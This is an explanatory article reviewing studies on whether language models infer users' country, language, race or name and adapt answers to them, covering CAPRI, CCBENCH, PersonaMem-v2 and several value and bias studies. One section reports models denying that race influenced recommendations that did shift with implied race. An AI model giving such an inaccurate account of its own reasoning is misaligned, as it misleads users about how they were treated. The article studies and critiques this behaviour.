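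Steered stories were almost as varied as unsteered ones. The judge found them less stereotyped than stories with a stated country in every language except French, and more faithful in every language except Turkish. But some of the published examples get the country wrong. Asked for a local dish, the model offered a Syrian dip when steered towards Turkey and Ukrainian borscht when steered towards Russia. Asked for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Bangladesh described one from Tamil Nadu in southern India. The vector apparently steers answers to the right part of the world more reliably than to the right country, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to treat people's cultures with more care.

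### Weak language skills can look like ignored culture

The formula for the gap compares questions that differ in two ways, because removing the country also means switching from English to another language. A model that is bad at Bengali will get more Bengali questions wrong whether or not it infers Bangladesh from the language. Aya-8B, which had the 68-point gap, also failed to give a valid answer to 11% to 18% of questions without a country, depending on the question type, so its score probably reflects some plain incompetence.

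Language skill can't fully explain the gap, because the gap also appeared when nothing was translated. Gemma 2 9B gave the American answer to 59.9% of the American questions in English, and to 89.5% when they followed the sentence "I live in the United States". The first figure is lower because English alone is a poor clue to where someone lives.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separate language skill from access to local knowledge. They tested about 80 models in 13 languages on multiple-choice questions that need no cultural knowledge and on others about local matters, mostly from regional tests. Each model answered both kinds in English and in the local language.

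Raw scores on the two kinds aren't comparable, because one set may simply be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing, which gives every question a difficulty b and every test-taker an ability θ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They estimated a separate ability for each model, kind of question and language, and then calculated three differences:

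- GlobalGap = θ(general, local language) − θ(general, English)
- LocalGap = θ(cultural, local language) − θ(cultural, English)
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap measures skill in the language. The LocalGap mixes skill with access to local knowledge, so subtracting the GlobalGap should leave only the access. These are the averages, with languages grouped by how much digital text and data they have:

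| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

On general questions, nearly every combination of model and language did better in English, by 0.79 on average, which would raise a 50% chance of answering correctly in the local language to about 69% in English. On cultural questions, the local language's disadvantage was much smaller, and Chinese and French did better than English. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases. So a model that does worse on Nepali culture in Nepali than in English may still have better access to that knowledge through Nepali, but its weak Nepali hides the benefit.

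The stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language penalties. They answered most cultural questions better in the local language, even before any correction for the penalty. Models also did especially well in the language of the country where they were built.

The KnowledgeGap may be overestimated, though. The general questions were translated from English, while the cultural ones were written in the local language and a model translated them into English. If translation makes questions harder, it would lower the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the cultural ones, and both errors would inflate the KnowledgeGap. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions, which should reduce the problem but can't remove it. Models may also have seen the original exam questions in training.

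Zhang and colleagues put "In [country]" before the cultural questions in both languages. Their results show that a fair comparison has to account for the model's skill in each language, and that a local language can help when the country is stated. Because the questions already named the country, the results don't show whether a model would infer it from the language.

### Spanish is not a country

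Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested that inference on 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked 44 factual questions in 12 languages without mentioning any place, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "What is the legal drinking age?"

To measure American bias, they subtracted the rate at which the American answer would appear anyway from the rate at which it did appear:

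B_US = P_observed − P_expected

The subtraction is needed because the American answer is sometimes also the local one. The test's answer key gives a drinking age of 21 for both Indonesia and the United States, so "21" is not evidence of bias. Across the languages other than English, the American answer was locally correct 26% of the time but appeared in 50% of responses. The average bias was therefore 24 percentage points, ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4.

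In most of these cases the models still took the language into account. In 17.5% of responses, they gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. In 8.7%, several local answers were possible and they chose the one that matched America. For example, a model might answer a question in Spanish about emergencies with 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. In only 6.5% did they replace the local answer, as when a model answered a French question about "the constitution" with the American one of 1787. The pumpkin mistake is therefore less common than an unnecessary mention of America.

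Training models to follow instructions made the American bias worse, because the trained models listed more answers and tended to include America. It's debatable how bad this is. A Korean speaker who asks for their international phone code may well live in Los Angeles, and a list is a sensible response to a question that doesn't say where the user is. But the foreign country on the list is too often America.

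Many countries can share a language (French is official in 29), so even a model with no American bias has to choose among them. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models favoured larger countries, and the logarithm of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation. In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. A Bolivian who writes in Spanish may therefore get an answer adapted to the wrong country, and the obvious remedy is to name Bolivia in the question.

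### Does Chinese bring out Chinese values?

Questions about phone codes have correct answers, but advice on family or work depends on values. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Doris Zhang argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 that the language of a question changes the values in the answer. They gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 a series of psychological tests, each 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*).

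When asked in Chinese, both models gave answers that psychologists associate with East Asian cultures. They chose circles that overlapped more to represent a person and their family or colleagues, and they more often explained people's behaviour by the situation than by personality. They also rated change as more likely, for example that two children who fight in kindergarten would become lovers as adults. When asked to recommend an advertising slogan for insurance, the models leaned towards slogans about protecting the family in Chinese and about personal peace of mind in English. The English instruction "You are an average person born and living in China" produced answers much like the Chinese ones.

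Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this. They point out that the study used only 4 to 12 items per task, and asking the same few questions a hundred times reveals little about how a model would answer others, however precise the results for those few. They wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four tasks and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5. They found no overall effect of language on any task.

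Sun and Wang's result doesn't settle the matter either. They had to write new test items because Lu and colleagues hadn't released theirs, and they made the models give reasons for their answers, which could have changed the answers. In the task about explaining behaviour, they told the models to answer as "an average Chinese person" in both languages, which could easily have hidden any effect of the language. They still found significant effects in 7 of the 32 combinations of model and task, when chance would produce one or two. Most likely, language sometimes shifts the values in an answer, but not reliably enough to predict how a given model will answer a given question.

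*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how close models' answers come to those of Chinese people, which neither of the earlier experiments shows. It gave ten American and ten Chinese models a 36-item questionnaire about moral priorities and 19 items from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. The models answered in English or Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or no persona. The researchers then measured how similar each model's pattern of answers was to those of thousands of real respondents.

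All 20 models' answers were closer to the Americans' answers. On the World Values Survey items, similarity was about 0.30 higher for the American respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Using the respondents' own language raised similarity by 0.042, and giving the model their nationality as a persona raised it by 0.038. On the moral questionnaire, the increases were 0.017 and 0.014. The effects of language and persona were therefore similar and very small. Models from Chinese companies had nearly the same American lean, which suggests that it comes more from shared training data and methods than from the developer's nationality.

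The moral questionnaire is the weaker of the two measures. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so it doesn't separate the two groups well. The World Values Survey items separate them well, and much of the difference comes from a few questions. Like the Americans, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

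### When the local language moves the answer the wrong way

A local language can also move answers further from local opinion. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, gave answers broadly in line with the survey when asked the same questions. But when asked to write a film or podcast about, say, a Kenyan person doing one of these jobs, the models made the main character male more often than their direct answers implied.

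This skew was significant in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant when prompts about the same countries were in English. Every prompt named the nationality, so the difference came from the language. Kazemi and colleagues note that the stories resemble films and television, in which about three quarters of characters are male. A model writing in Hindi may be drawing on Hindi media rather than on what Indians think or do.

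*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that in personal dilemmas, asking in the local language moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions, and that naming the country had a larger effect.

The clearest example involving advice is about mental health. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, described a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy, and asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to recommend a therapist. They asked in English and in Chinese, and told the models to answer like someone from China or from the United States. ChatGPT-4o averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the assigned country made no significant difference. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 70 in English and 46 in Chinese, and this gap was almost twice as large with the Chinese background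 as with the American one.

Bilingual people similarly show more favourable attitudes towards mental health care when they read about it in English. The models therefore moved in the right direction if the goal is cultural fit. But a tired and unhappy person who writes in Chinese needs help as much as one who writes in English, and stigma is a poor reason to mention therapy less. The experiment used one short description and asked for a number instead of advice, so the difference in a real conversation could be smaller. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the friend's depression at 40 in all 200 Chinese trials, so repeating the question added little evidence.

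## When the model recognises a background but does not use it

An assistant that gives a Korean user an American answer may have missed the signs that the user is Korean, or it may have recognised them and not used them. More training on Korean names and shops would help only in the first case. Arif and colleagues similarly point out that a model can have knowledge of customs without relying on it.

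### One answer, two steps

The formula that Miao and colleagues use, a sum over the user's possible backgrounds, separates inferring a background from acting on it. Suppose a user who signs as Antoine asks for the reading on a thermometer marked in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and suppose he can only be French or American. If X is the conversation so far, then

P(Celsius | X) = P(Celsius | X, French) · P(French | X) + P(Celsius | X, American) · P(American | X)

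Suppose a model is 80% sure that Antoine is French and always uses the local unit. It will answer in Celsius 80% of the time. So will a model that is certain he is French but gives French users Celsius only 80% of the time. The researchers can't distinguish these models by counting Celsius answers, so they have to ask the model separately for the user's background.

*Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?* (2025) checks whether models can work out people's values from a conversation, but even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the models use those values when they answer.

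### CAPRI and the thermometer

Miao and colleagues built a dataset called CAPRI to measure both steps. It has 4,992 short English conversations with users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each conversation ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows, how big a room is or how much a chair costs. The researchers used pictures because a written description could have hinted at a unit.

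A language model wrote the conversations with blanks in them and then filled the blanks with local details, including names, postcodes, newspapers and mains voltages. Every conversation comes in six versions. For a French user asking customer support about the thermometer, they look like this:

| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Bare question | "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" |
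| Neutral chat | The support chat with all local detail removed |
| One implied cue | The chat up to the name Antoine, then the question |
| Two implied cues | The chat up to his phone number, 06 12 34 56 78, then the question |
| Two implied cues, full chat | The same chat, continued to its natural end |
| Stated country | The neutral chat plus "I am from France" |

The conversations include 3,672 that test measurement units and currencies. The researchers gave each of these to seven models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 4. In one test the model had to name the user's country, and in another it had to answer the user's question. The researchers scored only the unit in the answer, so a model could misread a thermometer and still be marked correct.

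### Recognition rises faster than use

The models could almost never name the country from the bare question or the neutral chat. One implied cue raised recognition to about 80%, and two made it nearly perfect. The models used the right unit 30% to 60% of the time at the start, since a guess is often correct, but this rate rose far more slowly than recognition did. Stating the country narrowed the gap between recognition and use for every model family except Llama, which seemed unable to connect even a stated country with its units.

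The other models could recognise a French phone number, and they could use French units for a user who claimed to be French, but they often failed to use those units when the user only implied it through a phone number. Their main problem was therefore not ignorance of local units.

The gap is more striking than it looks because the unit test is more lenient than the country test. A model that mistakes a French user for a Brazilian gets the country wrong but should still answer in Celsius. If models acted on their guesses, they should score higher on units than on countries, except for prices.

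Random guessing is also too low a baseline for the unit scores. Most of the ten countries are metric, so a program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right about 74% of the time. The models scored lower than this when they had no cues. An overall score is therefore good evidence that a model is using the user's background only if it is well above 74%.

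The models' defaults also suggest that the two steps are poorly connected. Given only the question, the models mostly declined to name a country, but they named the United States more often than any other. The larger Qwen model named it 94% of the time. Yet the models' answers leaned towards metric units rather than the units Americans normally use. Prices did fit an American default, and Gemini gave all of its prices in dollars.

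The prompt told the models to suit the answer to the user's preferences and cultural background, so they failed to do what they were asked, even if they noticed the cues and chose not to act on them. That choice could be reasonable when someone asks for family advice in Tamil without such an instruction. Ordinary users rarely give one, so the gap in everyday use could be larger.

The gap also shrinks, but does not disappear, when the language indicates the country. Miao and colleagues translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. The larger Qwen model identified the country easily, but still gave 29% of its prices in dollars when given only the translated question.

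People also make mistakes on this task. The researchers recruited annotators who had lived in each country and asked them to play the chatbot. The annotators chose the right unit 91.2% of the time when the user's cues came from the annotator's own country, where habit would often be enough. When the researchers mixed in conversations with American users, accuracy fell to 75.0%. The second figure is the better comparison for a model that has to set aside its default, but it covers only 124 answers and is probably too high, because the researchers had removed annotators who got most of their answers wrong.

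### Asking for the background first

Miao and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the models reasoned in writing before answering. In the other, the prompt also told them to infer the user's background first. Reasoning alone helped, and adding the instruction helped much more. With it, the best model in each family scored at least as well on units as on countries, though Gemini still had a small gap after a single cue.

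Smaller models gained less. The researchers searched the written reasoning for an explicit link between the user's background and the answer, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". When the models had the instruction and two cues, the researchers found such a link in 97% of the larger Qwen model's answers and 93% of the largest Gemma's, but in only 3% of the smallest Gemma's. These figures are probably a little low, because the search missed links that didn't use a word like "so" or "since".

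This remedy is more useful to developers than to users. A user willing to type "work out where I'm from before you answer" could more easily type "I'm from France", but a developer can put the instruction in a prompt that applies to every conversation. Many of the strongest current models also reason before they answer, so the gap in CAPRI's immediate answers probably overstates the problem for them. The gap is more representative of fast, cheap models, which many people use for everyday questions.

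The same gap appears in tasks unrelated to culture. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps that has mould inside and walks to the till. Strong models, including GPT-5, correctly identified whether the character was aware of the problem over 95% of the time. Most of them scored at least 30 percentage points lower when asked what the character would do next, often predicting that someone like Mary would report mould she couldn't have seen.

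Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried to fix this problem in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B judged characters' awareness correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted their next action correctly only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A reminder of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy on actions to 63.2%. This supports the view that the model had some of the ability but didn't use it, though Saxena and colleagues caution that the improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. Worked examples raised its accuracy on actions to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging whether an action was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

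Translation has a similar problem. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, found that models often recognise a culture-specific item in a novel but still fail to translate it correctly. Failing to use what they infer therefore looks like a general weakness of language models, one that cultural bias isn't needed to explain. Bias may still determine which answer the model falls back on.

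### Why units are a clean test, and how far they are from advice

Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because they are standard within a country, so there is a correct answer, and because using them doesn't require stereotyping. Nearly everyone in France wants Celsius, whatever their views on religion or family, so a model that infers a user is French can answer in Celsius without stereotyping them. The researchers left out British distances and room sizes because Britain mixes metric and imperial units.

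Advice has none of these advantages. Inferring that a user is Indian doesn't settle whether she should defer to her parents. A model that told Indian users to defer as readily as it gave French users temperatures in Celsius would be worse than one that ignored the cue. CAPRI is good evidence that models can fail to use a background they have recognised, but it can't show how often they should use one.

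The rest of CAPRI is a small step towards less clear-cut questions. In 1,320 conversations, the models had to choose a word for a time of day, such as "afternoon" or "evening", or for a quantity, such as "few" or "some". These words have no official local meaning, so the researchers measured how much the answers varied instead of whether they were correct. Answers for different countries differed fairly little, though the differences generally grew as implied cues accumulated. The table shows how often a cue changed the answer from the one given in the neutral chat:

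| Model | Two implied cues | Stated country |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.9% | 8.6% |

Implied cues changed answers about as often as a stated country did, and more often for Qwen. This counts against the idea that models ignore implied cues, but it is weak evidence that they adapt to culture, because any edit to the chat can change a borderline answer. The implied version changes two details, and the stated version adds one phrase. When Gemini labelled ten clock pictures, the first implied cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. If Brazilian, Iranian and Japanese details all change the answer in the same way, the model is responding to something other than the differences between those countries.

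### CCBENCH: following and rejecting customs

Varadarajan and colleagues tested how models use implied background in health advice, where the stakes are higher and the right answer depends on the individual. They created 60 personas, ten each for Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture. The customs came from Mosaica, a database of cultural health profiles, and each custom was linked to one or more values.

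Each persona accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each value at random, and the average over a custom's values determines how the persona treats that custom. For example, the Afghan custom of hesitating to ask questions depends on respect for authority and on politeness. A persona who accepts both values follows the custom, one who rejects both avoids it, and one who accepts only one is neutral.

GPT-5.2 then played each persona in 18 chats with an assistant. Three chats began with a question about health or daily life, and the other 15 began with opening messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The chats could not state the persona's culture. The tested model received this history followed by one of 52 questions from online health forums, giving 3,120 combinations of persona and question.

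For every custom that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how the answer should take it into account. It then judged which recommendations each answer had met. This gives three measures:

- The follow rate, F, is the share of recommendations met for customs the persona follows.
- The avoid rate, A, is the share met for customs the persona rejects.
- The combined score is their harmonic mean, 2FA / (F + A), which stays low unless both rates are high.

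The table shows follow rates as percentages, with avoid rates in brackets. In the last column, the prompt listed the customs and identified which ones the user follows or avoids.

| Model | No history | Chat history | History, step by step | Customs listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 (47.3) | 6.5 (51.7) | 10.3 (52.5) | 22.2 (50.9) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 (38.2) | 4.9 (45.3) | 10.5 (46.9) | 26.7 (39.4) |
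| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 (38.2) | 4.4 (46.0) | 5.1 (46.4) | 23.7 (27.7) |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 (39.7) | 2.6 (37.9) | 3.8 (39.0) | 14.5 (25.5) |

A fifth model, Qwen-3.5-397B, often failed to finish its answers when it had extra context, so its scores say little about culture.

### Why the avoid rate flatters the models

With the chat history, GPT-5.2 met 51.7% of the recommendations for customs the personas reject and only 6.5% of those for customs they follow. Varadarajan and colleagues call the first figure, the avoid rate, "stereotype resistance". That name makes the model look good at resisting stereotypes and bad at accommodating customs.

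But GPT-5.2's avoid rate was already 47.3% with no user history. If two Afghan personas ask about diet and only one keeps halal, a standard answer that never mentions halal food fails that persona and suits the other, although the model has inferred nothing about either. Adding the history raised the avoid rate by only 4.4 points, so most of the apparent resistance to stereotypes comes from default answers that happen to fit the user.

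Some personas who reject a custom may also be hard to tell apart from users who never had it. A persona who has abandoned the Afghan habit of hesitating to ask questions asks them, as most users do. If nothing in the chat suggests that the persona is Afghan, the model doesn't need to resist a stereotype about Afghans.

The history also helps less than the reported combined scores suggest. By the paper's figures, GPT-5.2's score more than tripled, from 0.036 without history to 0.115 with it. But the harmonic mean of the follow and avoid rates without history is 0.065, so the score less than doubled.

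*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that gives no credit for a neutral answer. It simulates 1,000 users who reveal their preferences indirectly, for instance in an email they want polished. The model has to pick the one option out of four that suits the user, and all four are reasonable in themselves. Pooled accuracy across OpenAI models such as GPT-5 and o4-mini was 48.9% when the user's preference fitted a stereotype of their background, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype.

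This is the opposite of the pattern in CCBENCH, where the models did better with personas who reject their culture's customs. The test formats probably explain the difference. In CCBENCH, a model can satisfy those personas by leaving culture out, while Jiang and colleagues' test made the models choose, and the models relied on stereotypes. The stereotypes in that test cover more than culture, and its users were also simulated, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high avoid rate as sensitivity to individuals.

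### Listing the customs isn't enough

Telling the model which customs the user follows raised GPT-5.2's follow rate only to 22.2%, and no model got above 26.7%. This suggests that inferring customs from hints is not the only difficulty.

Hints do make the task harder. Listing the customs raised GPT-5.2's follow rate by 18.7 points compared with no chat history. The chat history alone produced about a sixth of that gain, and telling the model to look for cultural cues step by step produced about a third. That instruction nearly closed the gap for units, so it helped much less with health advice. Once a model knows that a user is French, only one temperature scale fits, but knowing that a patient defers to her family doesn't determine what to say about her back pain.

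CCBENCH includes no questions about what the models inferred, so, unlike CAPRI, it can't separate recognising a background from using it. A model that missed a remark in the seventh chat gets the same score as one that noticed the remark and ignored it. Jiang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They cut the history to a quarter of its length by removing irrelevant conversations, but accuracy didn't significantly improve, so the difficulty probably lay more in interpreting the hints than in finding them.

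Some of the shortfall in the last column may come from the test. The judge checks each answer against every custom the persona follows or avoids, an average of nearly 16 for the Chinese personas. The Chinese customs include not booking appointments on the 4th, 14th or 24th and being reluctant to donate organs. GPT-5.2 selected questions that it rated as relevant to over 90% of the customs, but a good doctor wouldn't work all of them into an answer about tiredness. The researchers didn't measure how a good human adviser would score, so nobody knows how far 22.2% is from a realistic maximum.

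It is also unclear whether good advice should go along with every custom. The profiles include habits such as delaying care until symptoms are severe and stopping medication when symptoms fade. An answer could accommodate these habits by accepting them or by tactfully arguing against them, but only arguing against them is likely to be good for the patient.

Listing the customs also lowered the avoid rate of every model in the table compared with the chat history alone. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 46.0% to 27.7%, well below its 38.2% with no information. The most likely explanation is that naming a custom leads the model to bring it up, even when the model is told that the user rejects it.

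### How far to trust the scores

GPT-5.2 simulated the users, wrote the checklists and judged the answers, and it was also one of the models tested. It had the highest combined score when working from the chat history. It could have an advantage in reading hints that it wrote itself, or in giving advice that it rates highly as the judge, so its lead over Gemini is weak evidence that it is the better model. Comparisons between settings for the same model are more reliable, because any such advantage should affect most settings.

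The judging is the weakest part of the study. GPT-5.2, as the judge, agreed with the two human annotators 64% and 62% of the time. Varadarajan and colleagues consider this enough to make the checklist a robust substitute for human judgement, but the figures aren't corrected for chance agreement. When GPT-5.2 was given the chat history, its own answers met about 29% of all recommendations. If the judge and an annotator each ticked 29% of them at random, they would agree 59% of the time (0.29² + 0.71²). This estimate is rough because the annotators may have ticked more or fewer, but it suggests that the judge may be little better than chance on individual items.

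This kind of noise partly averages out over thousands of judgements, so the large differences, such as the rise in the follow rate from 6.5% to 22.2%, are fairly believable. A change of two or three points could easily be noise from the judge.

The simulated people may also be unrealistic. Real values tend to go together, but these personas accept or reject each one independently, which can produce combinations that few people hold. GPT-5.2 was also instructed to let the customs emerge in the chats, so the hints may be clearer than those in real conversations. CAPRI's chats are artificial too. One includes the remark that it feels like 25 °C, which reveals the user's preference for metric units, so there is no need to infer a country.

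### Conversational style and stated practices

In CCBENCH, models adapted more often to Afghan and Nepali personas' communication customs, which the personas revealed only through style, than to practices the personas stated directly. An example of a communication custom is saying "yes" to mean "I'm listening", and an example of a stated practice is leaving decisions to elders. This result goes against the suspicion that models respond only to what users spell out.

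The result shows that stating a practice outright doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. It doesn't show that a hint works better than "I am from Nepal", because both kinds of cue are implied.

Even so, the result is weaker than it appears. Varadarajan and colleagues trace the advantage mainly to personas who reject the communication customs. A persona with no taboo about discussing reproductive health, for example, is well served by the frank answer a model would give anyone. The models seldom adapted to a style the persona did follow. The comparison also depends on very few customs. The Afghan personas had five about communication and eight about practices, and the Nepali personas had four about communication and nine about practices.

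For Māori personas the order was reversed, and models adapted more often to practices. The researchers suggest this is because Māori practices stand out more in a chat. A request for time to say a *karakia*, or prayer, before taking medicine is harder to overlook than a habit of staying silent while thinking.

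## When names, associations and dialect do change the answer

Models sometimes use implied cues. When people ask where to live, where to study or what to eat, a name or a hobby can noticeably change the recommendations, and the user may never find out.

### Where to live and where to study

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven models for advice on behalf of imaginary Americans. The published version (2025) covers models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one request, a student in the last year of school gives their grades and asks for five universities. In the other, someone starting a job in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago gives a monthly budget and asks for five neighbourhoods. Each model received 8,600 versions of each request.

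The imaginary user was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the prompt could signal this in three ways:

- Stated: "Keep in mind that I am Black."
- Associations: the user mentions a sport, club, job, hobby or local amenity that people stereotypically link to the group.
- Dialect: the user's grammar follows a variety of English linked to the group, such as "I be in school" for "I am in school".

To find the associations, the researchers asked each model to list the ten most stereotypical sports, clubs and so on for each group, then removed any that came up for several groups. The cues are unusually strong because the models were responding to stereotypes they had supplied. Prompts with no cue contained generic details instead, such as "I play sports".

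The researchers then looked up the population of every recommended place in US government statistics. If R is the set of recommended places and g is the user's racial group, then

Mean Share(R, g) = (1/|R|) · Σ_{r in R} (people of group g in r) / (all people in r)

For example, if a Black user gets five neighbourhoods whose residents are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% Black, the mean share is 30%.

The table shows the published mean shares, averaged across models, as percentages. The neighbourhood rows leave out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because some of its published neighbourhood figures are copies of its university figures.

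| Advice and user | No cue | Dialect | Associations | Race stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods, Black | 10.4 | 11.0 | 21.0 | 37.0 |
| Neighbourhoods, Hispanic | 30.1 | 32.0 | 39.9 | 46.6 |
| Neighbourhoods, Asian | 11.9 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| Neighbourhoods, White | 45.0 | 43.0 | 50.7 | 45.8 |
| Universities, Black | 9.0 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 27.6 |
| Universities, Hispanic | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 32.4 |
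| Universities, Asian | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Universities, White | 79.7 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 81.3 |

For Black, Hispanic and Asian users, stating race had the largest effect, associations came next, and dialect did little or nothing. Associations moved neighbourhood recommendations 40% to 64% as far as stating race did, but university recommendations only 16% to 19% as far.

This may be partly because some of the neighbourhood prompts said "I really want to live near" a particular amenity. If the amenity is mostly found in Black neighbourhoods, a model can recommend those neighbourhoods just by following the request, without inferring the user's race. So the experiment is strong evidence that implied cues change recommendations, but weaker evidence that the models infer race from them.

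Saying "I am White" made almost no difference. For universities, the White share was already about 80% and couldn't rise much, but for neighbourhoods it could have risen much more. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the default answer already suits White users, whereas other users have to disclose their race to get recommendations that match them equally well.

Stating a user's race usually had more effect than associations did, but White users are also the exception here, since associations changed their neighbourhood recommendations more. Associations can suggest more than race. For example, golf, which the researchers list as a White-associated hobby, may also suggest wealth.

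Recommending neighbourhoods with a higher average share of Black residents isn't necessarily better advice. Someone who says "keep in mind that I am Black" may want a neighbourhood with more Black residents, but probably still wants a choice. Llama 3.1 70B treated these users as a uniform group, recommending the same few places to nearly all of them. Those neighbourhoods were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities, while the ones Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were home to more than half.

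The explanations changed too, even when dialect was the only cue. All users had the same transport needs, but the models were more likely to mention buses and subways to Black users, bike lanes to Hispanic users and driving to Asian users. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from ranking the words most distinctive of each group, which produces a list even if the differences are random. The university lists also include words like "got", "even" and "enough", which look like noise.

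### "Did my race influence your recommendations?"

After each set of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model this question and required a yes or no. If a "no" were accurate, the recommendations before it should look like those given to users with no cue.

For users who weren't White, they usually didn't. When GPT-4o answered "no" to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when there was no cue. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 17.8% and 11.3%. The answers were still informative, because the shares were far higher when the models answered "yes" (35.6% for GPT-4o and 46.8% for Gemini). But the models mostly acknowledged race when the user had stated it. When the prompt only implied it, they answered "yes" at most 7.7% of the time. They almost never answered "yes" to White users, even those who had asked them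 to keep their race in mind.

Calling these answers lies would be too strong, because a model writes its reply to the follow-up from the text of the conversation and has no dependable record of what caused its earlier answer. "No" may also be literally true if the model was responding to an amenity and never inferred a race. Some of the denials were consistent with the data. GPT-4o mini's university recommendations to Black users had a mean share of 11.18% when it answered "no" and 11.17% when there was no cue.

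Still, asking this question will often give a user the wrong impression. A better check is to start a new chat, repeat the original request without the detail, and compare the answers.

### Nine hundred names

An assistant may have a user's name in every chat, even if the user leaves out details such as hobbies. Pawar and colleagues used data on Facebook users to choose 30 popular first names from each of 30 countries. They told the models "My name is" followed by one of the names, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. A model judge checked whether each answer leaned towards each of the 30 cultures.

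The models had leanings even without a name, most often towards Japan and India. Pawar and colleagues therefore subtracted the default:

Effect of the name = (share of answers leaning towards the culture, with the name) − (share leaning towards it, without a name)

Korean and Russian names each raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that leaned towards the matching culture by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Indian names also had consistently strong effects. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers tested with half as many names, showed strong effects for Japanese, Korean, Indian and Turkish names.

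Irish, Brazilian and Philippine names had weak effects. In some models the effects were negative, meaning that an Irish name, for example, made Irish suggestions rarer than no name did. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models haven't learned strong links between these names and their cultures.

Another possibility is that many of the names are common in several countries. Mark is popular in Ireland, but answers to users called Mark leaned towards the United States in 10.1% of cases and towards Ireland in only 3.0%. Carlos is popular in Brazil, but answers to users called Carlos leaned towards Mexico three times as often as towards Brazil. The models may have plenty of information about Brazil and still treat Carlos as Mexican, but the advice is no better for a Brazilian user.

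Names raised the share of culturally slanted answers from 7.1% to 12.1% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Adding a name had an especially large effect when the question contained the word "tradition". People who ask about traditions are partly inviting the model to pick a culture, and the model can use the name to choose which one.

These results show that models act on names, but they don't show whether users would object. A Korean user who gets a Korean breakfast suggestion may be pleased, but the judge recorded only that the answer leaned towards Korea.

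### Why OpenAI found so little

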